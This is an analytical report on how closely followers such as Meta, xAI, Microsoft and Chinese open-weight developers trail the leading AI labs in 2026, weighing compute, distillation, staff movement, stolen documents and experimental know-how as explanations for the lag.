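xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, came closer to the top in August 2026. Its Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the older version of the index, against 63 for Claude Opus 5, as Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports. Grok 4.3 had scored only 38. Kimi K3, from the much smaller company Moonshot, was just behind Grok 4.6 and cost the same per task.

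Musk predicted that the next version, Grok 4.7, would surpass every existing model after more training on SpaceX's data. In September he rated it about equal to Opus 5.0 but not to the newer Opus 5.1 (凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026)). He had higher hopes for Grok 4.8, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters for which xAI wrote new training software. But on 10 November he said that it wouldn't be as good as Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Anthropic's model within months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). Musk has an interest in promoting Grok, so his admissions are better evidence than his forecasts. They suggest that xAI can get close to Anthropic's recent models, but that Anthropic has usually released a better one by then.

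Microsoft, which had relied heavily on OpenAI's models, trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling anyone else's model, and without synthetic text or open training datasets in pretraining. The model scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The mathematics score is so close to the maximum that it is little help in comparing the model with the best ones.

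Microsoft describes MAI-Thinking-1 as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not Anthropic's best model. Anthropic's Opus models are more capable and more expensive, and Opus 4.6 was already available when Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026. The gap may be partly deliberate, because Microsoft designed MAI-Thinking-1 to be cheap to run, and it uses only 35 billion parameters for each token.

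Its training cluster was also modest. By Epoch AI's conversion, the 8,192 chips had the theoretical speed of about 21,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, around a fifth of the cluster Meta had for Llama 4. Microsoft could draw on another year of published research, much of which it cites. The result shows that a developer can get this far without copying a rival's outputs, but not that a company without Microsoft's engineers and suppliers could do the same.

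### Computing power and results

Having fewer chips could explain why these developers fell short, without any missing know-how. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used for research, training and running their models at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same theoretical speed. The table shows them beside each developer's distance from the top of the index. These distances come from the new version of the index in October and November 2026, except for xAI's.

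| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Points behind the leading model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 0 |
| Meta's laboratory | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 14 for Muse Wonder, at least 8 for Muse Wonder Full |
| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 2 in August, on the older version |

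Anthropic led with roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power. It probably had less than Google DeepMind, whose best model was eight points behind. Meta's laboratory may have had nearly as much as Anthropic, or even more, since the ranges of the two estimates overlap.

These comparisons are rough. The developers trained their late-2026 models partly on chips they added that year, and the totals include chips used to answer users. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, while OpenAI spent about half, so the gap in research computing may have been smaller than the gap in the table. One of the main sources for Anthropic's total is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors.

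The estimates for the end of 2024 are closer to the time when Meta trained Llama 4. Epoch AI puts Anthropic at about 209,000 H100 equivalents and Meta as a whole at 500,000 to 800,000. It guesses that Meta's AI laboratory got about 45% of that, or 225,000 to 360,000. The share could have been as low as 25%, but a shortage of chips is still unlikely to explain Llama 4's shortcomings.

xAI even had chips to spare. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)). That was about half of what xAI had used at the end of 2025, although it was also building more. Perhaps xAI couldn't make equally good use of the chips, or perhaps it just preferred the money.

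### Other explanations for the failures

A developer with enough chips can still fall short because of poor leadership, which fits SemiAnalysis's account of Behemoth at least as well as missing know-how does. A team can know that it should run ablations and still skip them because two groups disagree and nobody settles the matter. A better manager might have fixed that without learning anything about training models.

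The developers also had different priorities. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would support its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users. It described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design". A company that wants a cheap assistant for billions of people may accept lower scores on difficult tests, whereas Anthropic sells its models mainly on how well they work.

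Chance is harder to rule out, because a developer makes very few runs of this size and can't repeat one with a different team. Successful developers also make serious mistakes. While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI measured progress on its private code, which it believed the model had never seen. Patel and colleagues report that the results looked very promising until OpenAI realised, partway through the run, that staff had copied some of that code from public sources and the model had memorised it. If GPT-4.5 had been a famous failure, analysts would probably list this among the causes.

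Meta's recovery doesn't settle the question, because the company changed its staff, management, data and computing power at about the same time. But the tenfold gain in efficiency suggests that better methods were a large part of it. Several of the likely mistakes also involved problems that already had published solutions, so the old team probably lacked the tests and experience to choose well among published options more than it lacked secret knowledge. Meta hired many people who had that experience.

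Google may be an example of the reverse. Axios reported in August that many of the company's leading researchers, including its chief scientist, had left, and that its Gemini models had had setbacks. Google still had its computing power and internal documents. But the departures may have been as much a result of the setbacks as a cause.

Meta's case is discouraging for a government that wants to use this experience as a control point. The company went from a widely mocked model to fourth place in a year, without anyone publishing the missing know-how. Few others could spend what Meta did, but a large state could. Meta was trying to match the best models, which a developer that only wants a general agent doesn't need to do. MAI-Thinking-1, the first model from Microsoft's new development process, can already use software tools and fix bugs in large programs.

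## How quickly followers catch up, and by what routes

Meta spent billions of dollars to recover from Llama 4, but several developers with far less money stay within months of the leaders. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding when the leading closed models first did as well as a follower's best model. Most estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, the best of which are Chinese.

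### Current estimates of the lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

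Epoch AI measures the lag with its own Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks. Its latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that the lag has averaged four months since January.

The two figures differ partly because they count waiting time differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days because a month passed without a better open-weight model. Epoch AI averages over every day, so its figure includes such waits. But it also treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, which shortens the lag. If it required a strictly higher score, the average would be six months.

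The difference in scores supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024:

8 / 14 × 12 months ≈ 6.9 months

Releases also come weeks or months apart, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that matching the follower to either model distorts the lag, and prefers to fit smooth curves to the leaders' and followers' scores and compare the curves.

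Other estimates cover particular abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills such as breaking into simulated networks, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports its figures. Barry made a later estimate for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

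| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed, length of task | 4.4 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed, cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed, cyber | 6–7 |
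| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's range for cyber skills used to be six to ten months, while Epoch AI's general average was three months from 2023 to October 2025. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend on one index and projected a lag of zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that same date. Dborin also noted that the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

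None of these figures shows how long a follower will take to reach today's best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that in June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody could tell from the 3.4-month gap when an open-weight model would reach that score.

### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

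Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks by training on similar questions or choosing the version that scores best. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively. The LessWrong post found a longer lag on private tests, which fits that explanation, but it draws on only 17 benchmarks and about 110 results, and the private tests may also measure different skills.

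Old benchmarks also make models look equal once several get nearly everything right, even if one is much better at harder work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses a different set of tests for each period. It also claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite its high scores.

Closed developers don't release everything they have. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that a company may have reached a given score with a private model months before its customers could use a model that scored as well. A regulator estimating how far ahead a company's knowledge is would have to add those months to the published lag.

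### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 and its paper on 20 January 2025, 130 days later.

Raschka's chart also puts R1 130 days behind, which implies that it had roughly matched the models OpenAI released in September. OpenAI had since released the full o1, in December. An updated R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, about level with the full o1's 142.7. By either comparison, the delay was four or five months. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, told ChinaTalk that Western companies had a much more significant lead with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

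DeepSeek may have had help from OpenAI's models. OpenAI accused it of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and R1's pretraining data included text that OpenAI's models had written. But R1-Zero learned without worked examples, so DeepSeek had its own working method. Like later builders of the atomic bomb, it also knew the effort was likely to succeed, because OpenAI had already done it with o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had shown it was possible.

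### An advance that took longer to match

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber skills that AISI had seen. In October Barry placed the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months before. If that is right, no open-weight model had matched the stronger April model nearly half a year later.

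The followers may have lacked the compute for a model that large, or cared less about cyber skills, so the delay doesn't show that a secret technique was responsible.

Feedback from users may give closed developers a longer-lasting advantage, because a rival could know exactly how to train on it and still lack the users. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects closed developers to pull ahead by continually training their models on this feedback. He calls this the first clear technical area they could dominate.

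### Staff who move between companies

An engineer who changes jobs can pass on almost anything they know about training models, including which experiments failed and which warning signs to take seriously. This route is also the hardest to block legally, as xAI found when it sued OpenAI over employees who had left xAI for OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left" at around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI filed a new version with more about Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, and Lin dismissed it for good in June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to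 reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Lin held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A departing engineer can still be liable for taking files, and xAI sued one separately. But other developers can evidently learn a good deal from a new employee's general experience without being held liable.

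Hiring doesn't always favour followers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and says that most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. Meta recruited from its rivals only by paying far more than they did.

### The theft of Google's documents

The clearest case of theft concerns infrastructure. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential documents, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models, and prosecutors said he planned to copy and upgrade Google's computing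 platform.

The judge later set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stand (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

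Stolen documents transfer only the knowledge that somebody has written down. The laser builders couldn't make a working device from documents alone, and Google's platform also depends on its hardware and staff. The convictions show that one employee could take thousands of pages, but not that the files helped anyone train a model. A government that relied on secrecy would therefore need much better security at the companies.

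### Distillation

Distillation gives a follower some of a rival model's capabilities without revealing how the rival trained it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

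Lambert estimates that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That is a lot of text for the later stages of training. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set could be about 20 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model.

The results of distillation vary with the size of the smaller model and the task. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on one science benchmark and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics benchmark. It guesses that the reduction across a broad range of abilities is several-fold but less than tenfold.

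Distillation also becomes less useful as developers do more reinforcement learning, because that requires a model to learn from its own attempts. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge writes that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from practising on problems with checkable answers. Lambert agrees, and doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese models. Both have experience with distillation, but Millidge also has a reason to play down the harm, because his company, Zyphra, distils other developers' models.

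In some exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics. This let DeepSeek use Claude as a verifier, but it didn't show how Anthropic had trained Claude to judge answers.

In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and Anthropic has now named seven. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither disclosure measures how much the practice contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Lambert thinks stopping it completely is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models.

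### Rediscovery and publication

A follower who works out a method independently gains the practical skill and experience of making it work. DeepSeek's R1 is the main example in language models. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though Epoch AI says public information about it was limited.

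Rediscovering what published recipes leave out usually takes a lot of compute. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from rivals, they still do most of the searching themselves.

A follower that succeeds may publish its method, and the leader can't prevent it. OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret, but DeepSeek's paper gave others a workable alternative four months later. Publication passes on only the know-how that authors choose to write down, however. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a complete data recipe. Details can also be published too late to help, as DeepSeek's supplement was for the DAPO team.

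Leading developers also read published papers. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas helps poorer developers much more than richer ones, because a company with ten times the compute can use the same idea in a larger training run.

### Converting a lag into compute

A lag in months is hard to compare with a shortage of chips, but a simple formula puts both in the same terms. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of *g* each year. A follower whose methods are *L* months out of date then needs more compute than the leader to reach that level, by a factor of

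*g*^(*L*/12)

The table gives this factor for three lags. Estimates of *g* vary widely, so it uses a fairly low value and a high one.

| Lag | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 5.6 |

At *g* = 3, a developer six months behind could therefore catch up by using about 70% more compute. Even at *g* = 10, it would need only about three times as much, which a rich company or a large state could probably afford.

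The calculation assumes that the whole lead comes from know-how, which seems to be wrong for R1. On that assumption, a lag of 130 days implies that DeepSeek needed 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as OpenAI. But Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If that is even roughly right, DeepSeek was later but used much less compute, so outdated methods can't have been what held it back.

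Part of any lag is the time it takes to train a model. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned a new method on the day of a rival's release might still need three months for the training run. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only about two months after the release of the model it matched, so the company must have started work well before it could study that model.

Money and chips account for more of the gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Chinese developers have evaded some American restrictions by smuggling Nvidia chips, but they still don't have enough. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put them up to nine months behind. According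 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, closing the loopholes for chips, chipmaking tools and models could extend the American lead to years.

The measured lag is at most a rough upper limit on how much secrecy delays followers, since a shortage of chips would leave them behind even if they knew everything. The limit is rough because distillation, which trains followers' models on the outputs of leaders' models, shortens the lag. If leaders stopped selling access to their best models, followers would lose this shortcut and the same secrets might delay them for longer. Unreleased models could also make the true lead longer than the published one.

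tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that policymakers should instead ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, bought environments, spying and returning staff. A slowdown would leave them with fewer new American models to learn from, but they would keep their own researchers and everything already published. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) gives those developers' own ability much of the credit for the narrow gap. If that is right, they could go on improving after the leaders had stopped.

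## Whether the craft is only compute spent on experiments

A developer that doesn't know which choice a rival made can try the alternatives and keep the best one. If that always works, the unpublished craft is just experimental results, and anyone with enough chips can reproduce them. A government would then not need to guard the craft separately, because a limit on chips would also limit how fast outsiders could run the experiments.

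The claim that the craft is only compute spent on experiments is almost certainly true if compute is unlimited, so the important question is how much compute the experiments need. The claim is a poor guide to policy if they need so little that no plausible limit on chips would stop them, or if skilled people need far less compute than others to get the same results.

### What developers spend on experiments

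Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that never came out. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they are partly forecasts.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

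| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

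OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, according to Epoch AI, even though GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. For 2026, the company committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes (Epoch AI).

A company that follows the leaders can learn from them what works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu say that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

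The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.6 million for the final run alone, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. If that run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at the three companies in the table, the research compute cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. Analysts' estimate of over $500 million is for all the hardware DeepSeek had bought, which it could also use for other models.

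### The cost of testing one change

Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 gives enough detail to estimate the cost of a single experiment. The company first trains a ladder of small models with its existing design and fits a curve to the results:

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *E*

*L* is the model's error in predicting text and *C* is the compute used to train it. *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, while *A* and α describe how the rest of the error falls as compute increases. Microsoft then trains models with the proposed change and uses the curve to find how much compute the old design would have needed to match each one, which gives the compute efficiency gain.

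When Microsoft tested whether to put experts in every layer, it used models of four sizes, from 365 million to 2.6 billion active parameters. At 100 tokens per active parameter, the low end of the company's usual range, training all four takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly 1/1,200 of the compute used to train MAI-Thinking-1 before reinforcement learning, so a developer could test hundreds of changes with the compute needed for one final run.

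Microsoft went through five major generations of the design and reports efficiency for the last four. Compared with the second generation, the third was 1.40 times as efficient and the fourth 1.69 times. The fifth, which became MAI-Thinking-1, stayed at 1.69 because it was mainly a larger model. The whole 69% gain therefore came from two rounds of redesign. A rival can now copy the published design without repeating the tests, or use 69% more compute to make up for not having it.

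*MAI-Thinking-1* also warns that the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows.

### Searching through 20 unknown choices

Suppose a published recipe leaves out 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to normalise queries and keys. A follower who starts from one guess and changes a single choice at a time needs 21 tests, counting the starting point. At Microsoft's price, that comes to less than 2% of a final run. Testing every combination would take

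2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tests

and use about 870 times as much compute as the final run.

Testing each change separately works well if the choices don't affect one another, but some do. A higher learning rate might help only once normalisation keeps the model stable, and normalisation might do nothing at the old rate. A follower who tried each change alone would reject both. Also testing each of the 190 possible pairs would catch this, and would bring the total compute for testing to about 18% of a final run's.

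If an experienced engineer or a good published guide settles 15 of the 20 choices, testing the rest one at a time takes 6 tests instead of 21, which saves only about 1% of a final run's compute. But testing every combination of the remaining five takes 32 tests instead of a million, which uses about 3% of a final run's compute and could easily be done.

Prior knowledge therefore helps little when choices are independent, but enormously when they all interact. Real recipes fall somewhere between these extremes. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the joint gain was well below what separate tests predicted, so the changes interacted. But Patel and Han's 49 pairings of model recipe and dataset suggest that a developer can choose the two almost separately, at least for small models.

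### Improvements that grow with scale

Small experiments help only if their results hold at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that processes text one token after another, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. In a review of AI progress for Epoch AI, Anson Ho draws on an earlier version of the paper and gives the advantage as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The revised paper reports 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one.

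The advantage grows because the transformer's error falls faster with each extra unit of compute. If both designs follow curves like Microsoft's, with the same *E*, then

gain = *k* × *C*^*p*

where *k* is a constant and *p* depends on the difference between the two values of α. On the figures in Ho's review *p* is about 0.42, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6.

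The earlier version of the paper projected a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP from all the improvements it studied. The revised version projects 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of text contributes a factor of 3.7. Changes whose benefits don't grow with compute contribute only a factor of 2.6. But the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Both projections therefore go at least five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic.

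If many improvements behave like this, someone with few chips will struggle to find them, because the benefit may be too slight to notice in a small trial. Small trials also often make a change look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer needs large runs to catch either mistake, which supports the view that the craft is mostly compute.

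However, the transformer took little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that its inventors used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the experiments in their paper, on one machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do that in a little over a day. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer already had about a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels, so researchers could see its benefits without a giant cluster, even though those benefits grew with scale.

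### Innovations that needed few chips

Barnett catalogued 36 published pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on, and added up the compute used in the original papers. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on hardware no faster than eight H100s.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no training, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and engineers only had to check that the answers matched. Some still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing the data structures used in training a model among chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

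Barnett counted only the successful experiments that researchers published. The totals leave out failed attempts, later full-scale tests and closed developers' own findings, which include much of the unpublished craft. The study is therefore good evidence that coming up with ideas takes little compute, but weaker evidence that it takes little compute to find out which ones to trust in an expensive run.

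The compute needed to develop innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed more than a negligible amount. If that continues, a typical one will need around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a compute cap at that level might slow progress. Barnett concludes that, for now, caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Barnett thinks some slowing would be worthwhile, and so had no motive to reach this conclusion.

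*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to argue that better methods can make up for restricted hardware. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used better chips and 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek-V3, but did no better. However, the comparison covers only the final training runs and leaves out the experiments in which DeepSeek found its more efficient methods, which also needed chips.

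### How much compute good judgement saves

Giving different researchers the same chips separates skill from compute more directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight research problems on subjects such as fine-tuning and choosing pretraining data. Each researcher, human or AI, had one H100 for up to 40 hours of computing. The researcher designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate Claude model wrote and ran all the code, so differences in programming skill had little effect.

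Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed / chip-hours the model needed

for the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's much older o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed only about 7% of its compute to match its final result. Between o1 and Opus 5.5, better judgement cut the compute needed by a factor of about 33.

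The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Older models often settled on their first working solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. Most of the better attempts combined published methods, and none of the 540 model submissions or the human ones had a component that was missing from the existing literature. Good judgement meant choosing well among published methods, which Meta's team also seems to have found hard with Llama 4.

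Some of this judgement may be stored experience that lets a researcher skip an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The best model's accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. A researcher who can predict results that well can save chips for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

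The multiplier may be smaller in real work, where researchers often have no quick, reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the human experts hadn't worked with the scoring hidden. Every test also ran on a single chip, so they didn't test judgement that people acquire only from very large runs.

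Even so, the results are evidence against treating the craft as compute alone. If a government halved a developer's chips, the developer might make up the loss with better researchers. Limiting the supply of such researchers wouldn't help much either, since an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by a human expert.

### Whether more researchers can replace chips

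Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from how the companies responded to prices:

ln(*K* / *H*) = σ × ln(*w* / *r*) + constant

*K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. If σ is 2 and wages double relative to the price of compute, a company will use four times as much compute per person. When σ is above 1, staff and compute are substitutes, so a company short of one can make up for it with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the work.

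Whitfill and Wu's basic model put the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. Their second model assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and it gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without more experiments. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper while the cost of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

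The data can't show which estimate is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. An inaccurate fraction would matter little if it stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the years.

The second model seems to fit a frontier company better, because its experiments have to grow with its models. A developer who wants only a competent general agent can aim for a fixed model size, and experiments at that size get cheaper every year. That developer may be able to substitute researchers for chips more easily, and a tool-only rule has to stop them too.

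Extra researchers can also speed things up a good deal when chips are a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an article from a research non-profit, considers a common formula for research output. With equal weights on compute (*K*) and labour (*H*), it is

output = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *H*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Setting ρ to −0.2 makes the two inputs mild complements. If *K* stays at 1 and *H* grows without limit, the second term disappears and output rises from 1 to 2⁵, or 32. Unlimited talent would thus speed up research about 30-fold before the shortage of chips stopped any further gain. The true value of ρ is unknown, and the more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of experimental compute to future research.

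### What a limit on chips would reach

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if improvements depend on scale, a cap on training runs will work better than people have assumed, and secrecy will work worse. Using the earlier version of the LSTM study, it compares a projected 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Secrecy would work worse because improvements become easier to spot as runs grow. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so nobody could have kept the idea hidden for long.

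The argument is strongest for pretraining. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but has no conclusive evidence. It also cites a paper which found that data filtering helps less as compute grows.

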